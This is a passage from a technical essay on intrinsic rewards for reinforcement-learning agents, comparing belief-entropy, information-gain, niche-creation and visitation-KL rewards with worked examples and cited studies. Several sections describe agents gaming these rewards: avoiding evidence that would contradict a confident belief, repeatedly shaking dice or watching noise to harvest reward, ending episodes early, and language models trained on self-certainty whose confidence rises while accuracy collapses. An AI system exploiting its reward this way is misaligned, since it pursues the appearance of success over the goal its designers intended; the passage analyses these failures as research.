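As with SMiRL's autoencoder, the rewards shift while the model learns. *From Curiosity to Competence* suggests how much the representation can matter. The study rewarded agents for empowerment, which is how much their actions determine what happens next. An agent with handcrafted states stayed where it started, while DreamerV3, whose learned latent model resembles IC2's, explored its whole starting room. The two agents also estimated empowerment differently, so the learned states may not be the only reason.

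### Objects the model leaves out

As Rhinehart and colleagues point out, Maxwell's demon would have no incentive to gather particles it didn't know existed. The training objective can leave an agent similarly unaware of an object even when it is visible.

A distant box might cover four pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 1, and differ from the background by 0.5 in every value. If the model leaves the box out of the reconstruction, the penalty is half the squared error, which is 1.5 nats or about 2.2 bits. If the box is equally likely to appear in any of eight places at each step, recording its position adds a penalty of 3 bits in the second term, so the model scores better by ignoring the box.

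A box that moves predictably takes almost no information to record after the first sighting, so small, erratic objects are most at risk of being left out. TwoRoom largely avoids this problem. In its larger version, a 30-by-30-pixel image shows a five-by-five-cell area, so each cell fills 36 pixels. The penalty for leaving out a particle with the same contrast would be more than 19 bits.

Sometimes the images don't contain the necessary information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses "estimation gap" for cases where the observations aren't enough to determine whether a system is violating a safety constraint. An IC2 agent would face a similar gap if tagged and moving objects looked the same in a single image. Rhinehart and colleagues' environments avoid this by changing an object's colour when the agent tags it. In a 3D room environment,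 for example, a bouncing box turns from yellow to purple.

### Objects that leave the view

The agent has an incentive to tag a particle only if its belief about an untagged particle spreads out once that particle leaves view. If the model instead predicts that the particle stays where the agent last saw it, or drops it from the latent state, the belief stays concentrated. The agent then gets as much certainty reward for turning away as for tagging, so it has the same problem as a SMiRL agent, which can get reward by facing a wall.

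The model must also store which particles the agent has tagged. If its beliefs about tagged and untagged particles become equally uncertain out of view, tagging brings no benefit once the agent looks away.

Training corrects some of these errors. When an object reappears somewhere unexpected, the second term of the objective penalizes the model's confident but wrong prediction. This only works if the training data include such reappearances. IC2's model trains on 50-step sequences, so it gets no direct training signal for tracking an object through a longer absence, although Doom episodes last 500 steps.

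*Flow Equivariant World Models* (Lillemark, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test, which uses the same simulator as IC2's 3D room. Six to ten coloured blocks moved around a square room, bouncing off the walls. Each model received 70 frames from a moving agent and then had to predict the next 70, given only the agent's actions. A latent model based on DreamerV3's soon produced a blurry average of many overlapping blocks. The paper's own model had less than a twentieth of the latent model's squared error. It stores what it has seen on a map and shifts the map whenever the agent moves. The map has separate layers that drift at different speeds, so a block's position on the map keeps changing while the block is out of view.

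The difference also affected planning. In eight test episodes where the agent had to approach a red block, it was, on average over the episode, 0.7 units from the ideal distance with the map-based model and 6.4 units with the DreamerV3-style model. The blocks move deterministically, so the blur reflects what the model failed to learn, not randomness in the room. IC2's room has only one box, which should be easier to track.

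A model needs to know a hidden object's velocity to predict where the object will be, and a single image doesn't show velocity. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained small networks to estimate positions and velocities from the latent states of three kinds of agent on simple control tasks. They scaled the errors so that 100 percent is the error of a network trained on shuffled answers. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7 percent and velocity errors between 3 and 22 percent. Models that learned from images did much worse on velocity than models that received the true state.

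Large video generators tend to make the other error and freeze whatever leaves the view. In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of them on scenes such as a cat jumping onto a bed while the camera turns away and comes back. The generators typically resumed the scene where it had stopped, with the cat still on the floor. In the one model family the paper singles out, going from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered the score for the state of returning objects from 0.66 to 0.62.

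In *WorldMemBench*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that good memory for still objects doesn't imply good memory for events. Of nine models, the one with the best memory for static content started only 31.7 percent of the events it was supposed to show. *MemoBench* (2026) warns that some generators look consistent only because they produce nearly static video instead of moving the camera. These systems generate video rather than a belief distribution, so the results show how IC2's model could fail but not how often it does.

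### Misplaced confidence

A model can track an object and still be wrong about how certain it should be. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied Dreamer-type latent models on four simulated control tasks. Each model predicted 50 steps ahead without new images, with disagreement among five predictors as the measure of its uncertainty. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted towards situations common in training. When the models received regular images to correct them, they stayed accurate from familiar starting states and recovered from unfamiliar ones.

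When an object is out of view, IC2's model is in a similar position, because it has to predict that part of the latent state repeatedly without correction. The parallel is imperfect because Berger and colleagues measured disagreement between predictors, not the entropy of a belief. Their result is more reassuring for IC2's exploration reward, which uses disagreement about a single step from an image-corrected belief, because they found disagreement informative over such short distances.

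Models of this type can also be too uncertain. Becker and Neumann (2022) give an example in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Someone tells you that a box contains a hamster, and then a cat jumps out. You would conclude that the person lied. But a training objective like IC2's conditions each belief only on past observations, so the model can't use the cat to revise its earlier belief in a hamster. It has to learn that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. In a simple test system, a model trained this way overestimated the system's randomness, while one that could revise earlier beliefs estimated it correctly. An IC2 agent with this bias would have too much reason to watch or stop objects that it could have predicted.

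An agent can behave well even when its model is inaccurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found agents that solved their tasks even though their latent predictions went wrong within a few steps. Those agents' reward at least came from the environment, whereas the reward for IC2's control policy comes from the model's beliefs. If the model is confidently wrong about an object the agent never looks at, the reward won't expose the mistake.

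Researchers can check for false certainty in a simulator, where they know the true state. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tracks the entropy and accuracy of the agent's belief. Low entropy with low accuracy would indicate false certainty. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) tests whether beliefs are well calibrated, so that a 90 percent interval contains the true value about 90 percent of the time. It reports learned beliefs that are both accurate and well calibrated, which suggests that false certainty is avoidable in at least some settings.

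Rhinehart and colleagues don't report such a test of their agents' beliefs. They do measure how often the trained agents stop the moving objects and how widely the objects' true positions vary over an episode, and an agent can't improve either result by being confident in a false belief.

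## Rewarding low belief entropy

The certainty reward uses only the current belief. Rhinehart and colleagues define it as the negative entropy of that belief:

r_t = −H(q_t) = E[log q_t(z)], with z drawn from q_t.

The reward is zero when the belief puts all its probability on one latent state, and negative otherwise. An agent that maximizes it tries to know the current location of everything at every step. For a given level of certainty, the reward is the same wherever things are and whether or not they have moved. The corridor robot's reward would have risen with each of its two moves, although the robot never found its goal.

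### Sensors that choose what to measure

Engineers were minimizing this kind of uncertainty long before anyone used it as an intrinsic reward. Hero and Cochran (2011), in *Sensor management*, survey methods for choosing the next measurement based on the results so far. A radar, for example, has to choose because it can transmit only one waveform from each antenna element at a time. Researchers in this field began using information measures in the early 1990s. Hero and Cochran write that in sensor management "the act of sensing is itself the control action", whereas in ordinary feedback control, sensors inform a separate action that changes the world.

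Entropy is useful here because many sensing systems have no obvious goal. Williams (2007), in *Information Theoretic Sensor Management*, gives the search for a stranded yachtsman as an example with a clear goal, which is to minimize the distance between the survivor and the supplies dropped from the air. A system that tracks many objects indefinitely has no such goal, so designers often minimize entropy. However, entropy weights every bit of uncertainty equally. Hero and Cochran point out that the best measurement for telling whether a substance is an explosive may be a poor one for telling which explosive it is. An agent with the certainty reward has the same problem, since a bit of uncertainty about a trivial detail lowers its reward as much as a bit about a particle's position.

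Roboticists apply the idea in active state estimation, where a robot moves to wherever its sensors will gather the most information about its own position or surroundings. Lecture slides from the University of Washington report tests in which a robot had to work out where it was. Random navigation failed in 9 of 10 runs, while active localization succeeded in all 20.

In pure sensing problems, minimizing entropy is the same as maximizing information gain. Williams shows why by splitting the entropy that remains after a series of observations:

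H(states | observations) = H(states) − I(states; observations).

If sensing doesn't affect the states, the first term on the right is fixed, so only the information term matters. *A theoretical look at information-driven sensor management criteria* (Aoki, Bagchi and colleagues, 2011) draws the same conclusion for the KL divergence. Rhinehart and colleagues mention this equivalence when they introduce belief entropy, but it doesn't hold in TwoRoom because tagging a particle lowers H(states). The agent can therefore become more certain of the future while its observations become less informative.

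Williams also proved that a sensor can do reasonably well without planning ahead. If the observations are independent given the state, picking the most informative one at each step gains at least half as much information as the best plan fixed in advance. There is no such guarantee against the best plan that adapts to what the sensor finds. The proof also doesn't cover actions that change the world, such as crossing a room to stop a particle, where the benefit may come many steps later.

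### Planning with a reward for beliefs

Planning for certainty was awkward in the standard framework because a partially observable Markov decision process attaches rewards to states and actions. The expected reward of a belief b is then a weighted average, Σ_s b(s) r(s, a), which cannot express certainty. For example, if being sure the particle is in A and being sure it is in B both earn zero, a belief split evenly between A and B must also earn zero, even though it has one bit of uncertainty.

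In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues describe an agent that can locate a hidden object without ever seeing it, by checking every place but one. No single state or action marks this success, and storing the agent's whole history in the state would make the problem vastly larger. In some tasks, such as medical diagnosis, a designer can reward a correct final guess instead, but surveillance never ends, so it has no natural moment for a guess.

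Araya-López and colleagues argue that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, for example when they send a robot to explore an area without knowing what it will find. This is their reply to the objection one could raise that information is always a means to something else, and that a well-posed problem would reward the real goal.

Their extension, the ρPOMDP, replaces the reward for states with a function ρ(b) of the belief. For certainty they use

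ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σ_s b(s) log₂ b(s),

where |S| is the number of states. This is the certainty reward plus a constant that makes it zero for a uniform belief.

Many planners rely on the value of a belief being the highest of a set of linear functions, which they can store as a list of vectors. Entropy is curved, so it doesn't fit. But negative entropy is convex, and Araya-López and colleagues proved that a convex reward always yields a convex value function. A planner can therefore approximate the reward from below with tangents. The tangent at a chosen belief b′ works out as

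Σ_s b(s) log₂ b′(s).

(The niche creation reward has this form, with the latent visitation in place of b′.)

With two cells, three tangents could touch the reward curve at an even belief and at a belief of 0.9 for each cell. At a belief of 0.75 for one cell, the true reward is −0.81 bits, leaving out the constant, and the best tangent gives −0.94. More tangents reduce the error, and Araya-López and colleagues show that it stays bounded as it accumulates over future steps. More tangents also require more computation, because with k tangents each update of an exact planner produces k times as many vectors as with one.

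Other planners avoid the approximation by planning online. In *Optimal Sensing via Multi-armed Bandit Relaxations in Mixed Observability Domains* (2016) and similar work, the planner builds a tree of the beliefs it could reach from the present one and calculates the reward at each. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) extends tree search to rewards that aren't convex, such as one given only when the probability of the most likely location passes a threshold. IC2 doesn't need a convex reward either, because its policy learns by trial and error and needs only the reward's value at the beliefs it reaches.

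When an agent also has a task, its designer must decide how much weight to give certainty relative to task reward. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, note that researchers usually tune this weight by hand, and they derive a fixed weight of one per nat of expected information from the free-energy tradition. On an 8-by-8 grid problem, their planner succeeded 66.5 percent of the time, against 2.5 percent for a planner that looked equally far ahead but valued only task reward. However, in three of the five problems for which they list the best weight, a weight of one half earned more task reward. The effect of the fixed weight also depends on the scale of the task reward. Multiplying every task reward by ten makes information count for a tenth as much by comparison.

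### A particle on a schedule

Suppose a particle circles the four cells A, B, C and D, moving one cell per step. An agent that knows this schedule and has seen the particle once is certain of its position from then on, whether it looks or not. It then earns the maximum reward of zero at every step, so tagging the particle can't increase its reward.

Now suppose the particle stays or moves on with equal probability at each step. If the agent looks away, the entropy of its belief rises to 1 bit after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.8 after three, and approaches 2. Tagging the particle before looking away would keep the entropy at zero.

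| Particle | Agent | Entropy of each belief | Entropy of the average belief over a long episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles on schedule | Looks away | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Moves at random | Keeps watching | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Moves at random | Looks away | Rises towards 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Tagged | Looks away | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The certainty reward depends only on the third column, so it gives the agent a reason to tag a particle only when the particle is unpredictable and the agent can't watch it all the time. Rhinehart and colleagues describe the reward as "agnostic to predictable changes". For example, it gives an agent a reason to build a fence around a wandering goat, but no reason to stop a train that runs on time.

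The agent's incentive to control things therefore depends partly on what its model can't predict. If the model can predict the motion of a bouncing box while the box is out of view, the agent gains nothing by stopping the box, so better predictions can lead to less control.

Rhinehart and colleagues plotted their rewards over the first 20 steps of selected episodes in their 3D room. When the agent turned to look at the box without trying to capture it, every reward except the certainty reward stayed relatively low. They rescaled each reward to run from 0 to 1, so the plots show when a reward was high for its own range but not which reward was larger in bits.

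### When there is nothing to find out

If the agent sees the full state, its exact belief is a single point at every step. The entropy is always zero and the reward is constant, so every policy is equally good. SMiRL, by contrast, still rewards the agent for keeping Tetris boards orderly in this setting. With a learned model, the entropy reward may still vary, but the variation comes from how well the model encodes each image.

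Rhinehart and colleagues note that the certainty reward reduces to active state estimation when the agent is uncertain only about itself, for instance about its position in a building where nothing else moves. The agent can look for landmarks, but there is nothing outside it to control.

### Certainty without control

Even in a world with moving objects, an agent can raise its certainty by choosing where to be. *Coastal Navigation* (Roy, Burgard and colleagues, 1998) draws on the example of sailors without satellite positioning, who stay near the coast because land helps them tell where they are. Robots can likewise lose track of their position in places that lack features or where passing people block their sensors. A detour along a wall can be sensible for a robot with a destination, but an agent rewarded only for certainty has no destination, so it may stay by the wall.

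Hiding from the particles is less attractive than it was under SMiRL, provided that the model keeps track of them, because the agent still loses reward for its uncertainty about each particle it can't see. The loss for each particle stops growing at 4 bits per step, when the particle is equally likely to be in any of 16 cells. If reaching the particle is difficult, the agent may learn to accept this loss.

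As with SMiRL in Tetris, the agent may also gain by ending the episode early, because −H(q_t) is never positive. The constant in Araya-López and colleagues' version reverses this incentive by keeping the reward from being negative, so a longer episode can only add to the total. The constant makes no difference when episodes have a fixed length.

A model that is wrongly sure creates a different problem, because looking can lower the agent's reward. Williams gives an example in which a single observation increases entropy, and the same numbers apply here. Suppose the model gives a particle a probability of 15/16 of being in its usual cell and divides the rest evenly among 16 other cells. The entropy is 0.59 bits. When the agent checks the usual cell, the entropy drops to zero if the particle is there and rises to 4 bits if it isn't.

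When the model's probabilities are right, checking leaves 0.25 bits of entropy on average, compared with 0.59 bits if the agent doesn't look, so checking increases the reward. But if the particle is really away a quarter of the time, checking leaves an average of 1 bit, and the agent gets a higher reward on that step by avoiding the evidence against its belief. Finding and tagging the particle could still make up for this later, but it would reduce entropy by at most 0.59 bits per step, and by even less if the model were more confident. Further training can correct the model if the exploration policy or chance produces the observations that the control policy has learned to avoid.

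### Language models rewarded for confidence

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models with a similar-looking reward, but the entropy is over the model's outputs, such as the next word or the final answer, and not over a hidden state of the world. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used low output entropy as the only reward and improved results on five reasoning benchmarks, with models from three families. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports gains from training on a single unlabelled example. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes such gains to abilities that the models already had. This kind of reward can also ruin a model quickly. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a model trained to minimize entropy produced the same character for every prompt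 after only a few updates. That paper instead proposed rewarding "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities are from uniform.

Self-certainty has a similar weakness. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), three models trained on self-certainty improved at first and then got worse. In reported runs with two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell to zero. On programming problems, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that training raised confidence in both correct and incorrect solutions, which made confidence less useful for telling them apart. These models can become falsely confident more directly than an IC2 agent can, because training changes the same probabilities that determine the reward.

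## Rewarding information gain about the state

The certainty reward is highest when the agent has nothing left to find out. The state information gain reward depends instead on how far the newest observation moved the agent's belief. Rhinehart and colleagues define it as

r_t = E[KL(q_t(z_t) || p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}))], with z_{t−1} drawn from q_{t−1}.

Here p is the model's prediction before it processes the new image. Since the agent may be unsure of the previous latent state, the formula averages over the previous belief. Unlike the certainty reward, this reward never gives the agent a reason to end an episode early, because a KL divergence can't be negative.

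Because of this averaging, the formula, taken literally, can reward the agent for staying unsure. Suppose a particle is in cell A or cell B with equal probability, and at each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. If the agent looks away, its belief remains half and half, so it has learned nothing. But the formula compares this belief with the prediction from A (0.9 and 0.1) and with the prediction from B (0.1 and 0.9), and each comparison gives 0.74 bits, so the reward is 0.74 bits. The effect disappears when the previous belief is certain, or when the reward compares q_t with a single prediction, p̂_t, that already averages over the previous belief.

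### What a look is worth

The agent can't know in advance what it will see, so its policy depends on the expected reward. If the model's probabilities are right, averaging the belief q_t over all possible observations gives back the prediction p̂_t. The expected divergence then becomes

E[KL(q_t || p̂_t)] = H(p̂_t) − E[H(q_t)],

which is the mutual information between the observation and the state. *Tape* (2026), a benchmark that tests how agents cope with changed rules, gives the same identity for beliefs about a hidden rule.

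When the model is wrong, the information gain reward can favour seeking out evidence that the certainty reward favours avoiding. In the earlier example, the model places the particle in its usual cell with probability 15/16. Finding it there earns the agent 0.09 bits. Finding the cell empty earns 4 bits, even though it leaves the agent less certain. If the particle is really away a quarter of the time, checking earns 1.07 bits on average, compared with the 0.34 bits expected under the model.

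### Shaking the dice

Rearranging the identity shows how the two rewards are related:

−E[H(q_t)] = E[KL(q_t || p̂_t)] − H(p̂_t).

The expected certainty reward is the expected information gain minus the entropy before looking. The two rewards rank actions in the same order only if every action leaves the entropy before looking unchanged. Tagging a particle lowers this entropy, as described earlier, but an agent can also raise it.

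Suppose the agent can see two dice, so it has no uncertainty about them. It can leave them alone, or shake them and then see neither, one or both.

| Action | Entropy before looking | Information gained | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dice alone | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Shake, see neither | 5.17 bits | 0 bits | 5.17 bits |
| Shake, see one | 5.17 bits | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
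| Shake, see both | 5.17 bits | 5.17 bits | 0 bits |

After a shake, the dice can show any of 36 combinations, so the uncertainty about them is log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits. An agent that sees one die gains 2.58 bits of information and still lacks the other 2.58. It earns a reward even though it knows less than it did before the shake. Rhinehart and colleagues describe the same possibility: an agent may cause "chaotic events" that it only partly understands, gaining more information than it would by standing still but ending up less certain.

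The agent earns most by seeing both dice, so the reward doesn't favour ignorance as such. But it gives the agent no reason to clear up the uncertainty it has caused. If looking at the second die takes a step, the agent earns 2.58 bits for looking, the same as it would for shaking the dice again and seeing one of them. Over the 100 steps of a TwoRoom episode, it can collect 258 bits either way.

Belikov gives the example of a single fair die, which provides ln 6 (about 1.79) nats of information, or 2.58 bits, at every throw. He calls this behaviour "camping on a toy" and thinks that changes to the agent probably can't prevent it, because every information-based reward has some version of the problem. He proposes changing the environment instead, so that each action uses energy and an agent with little energy moves more weakly and less accurately. This should discourage an agent rewarded for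 control over its surroundings, but it may not discourage one rewarded for information, because noisy movements have less predictable results and so leave more to find out.

Adding up the expected rewards over an episode of T steps shows where the unlimited supply comes from:

Σ_t E[KL(q_t || p̂_t)] = H(q_0) − E[H(q_T)] + Σ_t E[H(p̂_t) − H(q_{t−1})].

The first two terms are the entropy at the start and at the end of the episode. The last sum is the uncertainty added between observations, because something moved or the agent disturbed it. If nothing changes, this sum is zero, and the agent cannot earn more than its initial uncertainty. If things keep changing unpredictably, the total reward can grow throughout the episode. An agent can therefore earn more by creating uncertainty or by watching something already unpredictable, as the agents that kept Doom's monsters in view did.

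### Information that runs out

An agent can gain only a limited amount of information about fixed unknowns, such as the rules by which particles move. Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads, with equal probability. The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the type of coin, so no number of tosses can give it more than 1 bit of information about the type. The first toss gives 0.31 bits on average. Once the agent has seen a tail, it knows that the coin is fair and learns nothing more about the coin's type from further tosses. But if the latent state includes the face showing, each toss still gives the agent 1 bit of information about the state.

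Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, express the difference as a formula. They write θ for the unknown parameters of the environment, which stay fixed during an episode, and h_t for the history before the new state s_t. The expected surprise of that state is

E[−log p(s_t | h_t)] = I(s_t; θ | h_t) + H(s_t | h_t, θ).

The first term is the information the new state provides about the parameters, and it shrinks as the agent learns them. The second term is the randomness that remains for someone who knows the parameters. For the first toss of the coin, the surprise averages 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 bits are information about the coin and 0.5 bits are randomness.

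Researchers sometimes use the state reward when they want the parameter reward. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, information gain is meant to improve the agent's world model, but the agent with learned latent states receives the state reward. This reward can help improve the model while it is poor, since bad predictions produce large corrections. However, an agent with a perfect model of a die would still receive the reward at every throw.

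Parameter information is also hard to compute, because the agent must track the probability of every possible set of rules. Elmoznino and colleagues looked for an easier method using a sequence model that predicts the next state from the history without further training. They proved that in general environments, no reward calculated from a finite number of these predictions always matches parameter information on average.

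Their best practical candidate measures how much the current state improves the model's predictions of all later states. This reward is meant to measure learning about the rules, but it has an extra term that reintroduces state information, namely the information that the current state gives about the next one when the parameters are already known. For example, seeing a particle now helps to predict where it will be in a moment, even for an agent that knows exactly how particles move. The extra term vanishes when an action's outcome doesn't depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments.

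### The noisy television

A surprise-seeking agent can get stuck in front of a noisy television because the second term in Elmoznino and colleagues' formula never runs out. Rewarding state information instead of surprise helps only if the model treats the picture as noise. Belikov splits the entropy of an observation O, given the history h, in a similar way, with the latent state Z in place of the parameters:

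H(O | h) = E[H(O | Z, h)] + I(O; Z | h).

The first term is noise that remains even when the agent knows the state, and the second is information gain about the state. Belikov suggests using the comparison to identify useless randomness. When prediction error is high, little information gain indicates noise, while a large gain suggests that the agent has entered an unknown part of the map.

This works for white noise if the model leaves the individual pixels out of its latent state, as IC2's model probably would. If a pixel turns black or white at random, leaving it grey in the reconstruction adds 0.54 bits to the model's loss, while recording its colour adds 1 bit. But if a television jumps at random among eight large pictures, recording which one is showing adds only 3 bits and prevents a much larger reconstruction error, so training favours storing it. The agent then receives a reward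 of 3 bits at every jump, just as it does with a die.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on. The agent triggers the second kind of noise through its own actions, much as the dice shaker does. The researchers tested both kinds on agents rewarded for improving their predictions.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

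*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces the idea to two rewards that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. The first is the error of the model's latest prediction, which attracts the agent to noise. The second is the drop in that error after the model has trained on the new observation. Training can't produce lasting improvement on pure noise, so the second reward should fade there. In practice it is unreliable, because it compares two errors on a single random outcome.

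Hou and colleagues make the comparison steadier by averaging the old error. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other learns how large the first network's error typically was, for a given observation and action, before its last update. The reward is

r_t = (predicted log error before the last update) − (log error now).

The agent earns a reward if a transition is learnable, because the current error falls below the old error, but the two errors are about equal if the transition is pure noise. Under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed noise, Hou and colleagues proved that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained about the model's parameters, and that each is zero when the other is. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee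 that a larger reward means more learning.

They tested the method in several settings:

- **Handwritten digits.** One transition always led from a zero to the same zero, and the other led from a one to a random digit between two and nine. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method that estimates noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps and favoured the random transition in the meantime.
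- **A 3D maze.** The maze had 2,176 places to visit and came in three versions: without noise, with a wall of flickering pixels, and with an idle action that showed the agent a random photograph. Averaged over the three, the agent visited 1,348 places, 7.6 percent more than with the next best method. In the version without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did slightly better.
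- **Mountain car.** The researchers gave the car an extra action that froze it and returned random readings. This reduced the share of the state space that the agent visited from 76.5 to 67.0 percent. With a reward for disagreement among several models, like that of IC2's exploration policy, the share fell from 91.2 to 61.0 percent.
- ***Montezuma's Revenge*.** The agent began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed more than 40 million.

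Monitoring progress may have a drawback, since four of the six rival methods explored more in mountain car when there was no noise. Its lead over the disagreement reward with noise was only six percentage points, based on five runs with widely varying results. Monitoring progress seems to protect an agent against noise more clearly than it improves exploration in general.

Bhaskara and Wang instead aim to reduce the model's total error on everything the agent has visited. Each training update changes the error on every past transition, so calculating the improvement directly would take more computation as the history grows. But when they add up the improvements over all of training, without discounting, almost all the terms cancel. Each visit then contributes the error at the time of the visit minus the finished model's error on the same transition. This final error isn't available during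 training, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain after each update. The reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate.

The two rewards from 1991 are special cases. Setting the final error to zero gives the first, and using the error after one more update gives the second.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30 by 30 grid. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started on the boundary and moved for 35,000 steps. The table gives the model's average final error on the learnable half over five runs.

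| What the agent earns reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar positions (random network distillation) | 2.22 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

By step 400, the critic's estimate of the noise level on the random cells was within 5 percent of the true value, long before the model had learned the other, learnable half. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 70.9 percent of its time in that half, compared with 42.6 percent for an agent that moved at random and 95.3 percent for one that knew the true noise level.

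The simple progress reward did worse than moving at random, so rewarding progress isn't enough if the estimate of progress is too noisy. The experiment is also small. Random movement does well on a grid with no obstacles, and Bhaskara and Wang left out methods that compare several models. They haven't yet shown that the critic works with camera images.

Both methods avoid the television problem by using a reward that shrinks as the agent learns. An agent that had fully learned the rules of TwoRoom would earn almost nothing for finding a particle, and nothing extra for tagging it. Learning progress is therefore useful for the role IC2 gives its exploration policy, but it can't replace a reward that should keep motivating an agent after it has learned how its world works.

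### The alarm and the display

Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine shows that the choice of reward matters even for an agent that plans perfectly. At startup, the agent chooses between inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and play, which keeps the random display running. In both modes, it can also observe the alarm at every other step.

Viteri and colleagues compare the two choices by asking whether the records from one could reproduce what the other would have shown. An agent that inspects can reproduce the results of playing by copying its own record of the alarm and generating the display's output from the known probabilities. An agent that plays can't reproduce the inspection's answer, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. Any reconstruction of that answer is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one possible world.

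Several common rewards nevertheless favour playing. Besides surprise, they include:

- **A count-based novelty reward.** Playing produces a greater variety of observations. When the scoring period is at least 64 steps long, every optimal policy skips the inspection.
- **Empowerment.** Buttons affect the digit on the live display but have no effect on a blank one. Playing gives the agent an average of half a bit of control per step, and inspecting gives it none.

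A reward for information about which world is real does better. Viteri and colleagues assume the alarm has a one-half chance of never ringing. If it does ring, each possible delay is half as likely as the one a step shorter. The agent's initial uncertainty is 2 bits, and inspecting resolves 1 bit immediately. Inspecting is the best policy over any finite period, or with any discounting of later rewards. The same holds for the Brier reward, which measures the squared change in the agent's probabilities.

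Inspection loses its advantage if the agent sums its rewards forever without discounting. After ten silent alarm checks, the chance that the alarm will still ring is only 1 in 1,025. That chance keeps falling but never reaches zero in finite time, and the agent's average uncertainty approaches zero. An agent that never inspects therefore also collects the full 2 bits in the limit.

How a reward measures the change in belief also matters. In another example, the agent can either learn four random bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain favours the first option, by 4 bits to 3. A reward for the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities favours the second, because the agent updates its beliefs more often. Learning all four bits at once changes the probabilities by 1.875 in total, while learning three separately changes them by 1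 each time, for a total of 3.

Viteri and colleagues proved that the undiscounted totals of the information and Brier rewards avoid such failures if the sets of possible worlds, actions and observations are all finite and the agent initially gives each world a positive probability. Under these conditions, a policy that explores strictly better than another always earns a strictly higher total. The alarm example falls outside this guarantee because it has infinitely many possible delays. The guarantee also covers some infinite sets of worlds, under further conditions that rule out problems such as the endlessly postponed alarm. All these results assume that the agent calculates its beliefs exactly, and none comes from training an agent.

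The guarantee applies to information about a fixed unknown, so it does not cover the state information gain reward. If an agent with the state reward uses a latent state that includes whatever the display shows, the state determines each observation. The expected information gain then equals the entropy of the observation, which is also its expected surprise. This agent would skip the inspection, as a surprise-seeking agent does, because the answer about the alarm yields 1 bit once, while the random colours on the live display yield 1 bit every second step for as long as the machine runs.

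## Rewarding beliefs that match the record: niche creation and the KL reward

The certainty reward depends only on the current belief, and the state information gain reward depends only on the last two beliefs. An agent can earn a high reward from either while its environment keeps changing. The niche creation reward and the visitation-KL reward instead compare the current belief with the latent visitation q̄, the average of the beliefs held so far in the episode. Both are lower when the environment keeps changing, even if the agent can track every change.

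### Surprise minimization applied to beliefs

Rhinehart and colleagues define the niche creation reward as

r_t = E[log q̄(z)], with z drawn from q_t.

Niche creation can be described as SMiRL applied to samples from the agent's beliefs. The agent can't see the state, so it draws possible states from its current belief and averages their log-probabilities under the record. The result is the negative cross-entropy, −H(q_t, q̄).

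The agent loses reward when the world is in an unusual state and when it is unsure what state the world is in. For example, a record might give a particle a probability of 13/16 of being in cell A and 1/16 of being in each of cells B, C and D. The agent earns the most, −0.30 bits, when it is certain the particle is in A, where it usually is. It earns −4 bits if it is certain the particle is in B, and −3.07 bits if it thinks all four cells are equally likely.

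The reward also gives the agent a reason to stop things it can already predict, and better predictions can't remove that reason. The particle that circles four cells on a known schedule brings no penalty under the certainty reward, but under niche creation the penalty is 2 bits per step over a long episode, because the record spreads over all four cells.

### A reward for being as uncertain as usual

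The visitation-KL reward, the main reward of IC2, subtracts the log-probability of each state under the current belief:

r_t = −KL(q_t || q̄) = E[log q̄(z) − log q_t(z)], with z drawn from q_t.

With the same record as before, the two rewards favour different beliefs:

| Belief about the particle | Niche creation | Visitation-KL |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly in A | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Same probabilities as the record | −0.99 | 0 |
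| All four cells equally likely | −3.07 | −1.07 |
| Certainly in B | −4 | −4 |

The visitation-KL reward is highest when the belief has the same spread as the record, so an agent that is as uncertain as usual gets a higher reward than one that is certain of the usual state.

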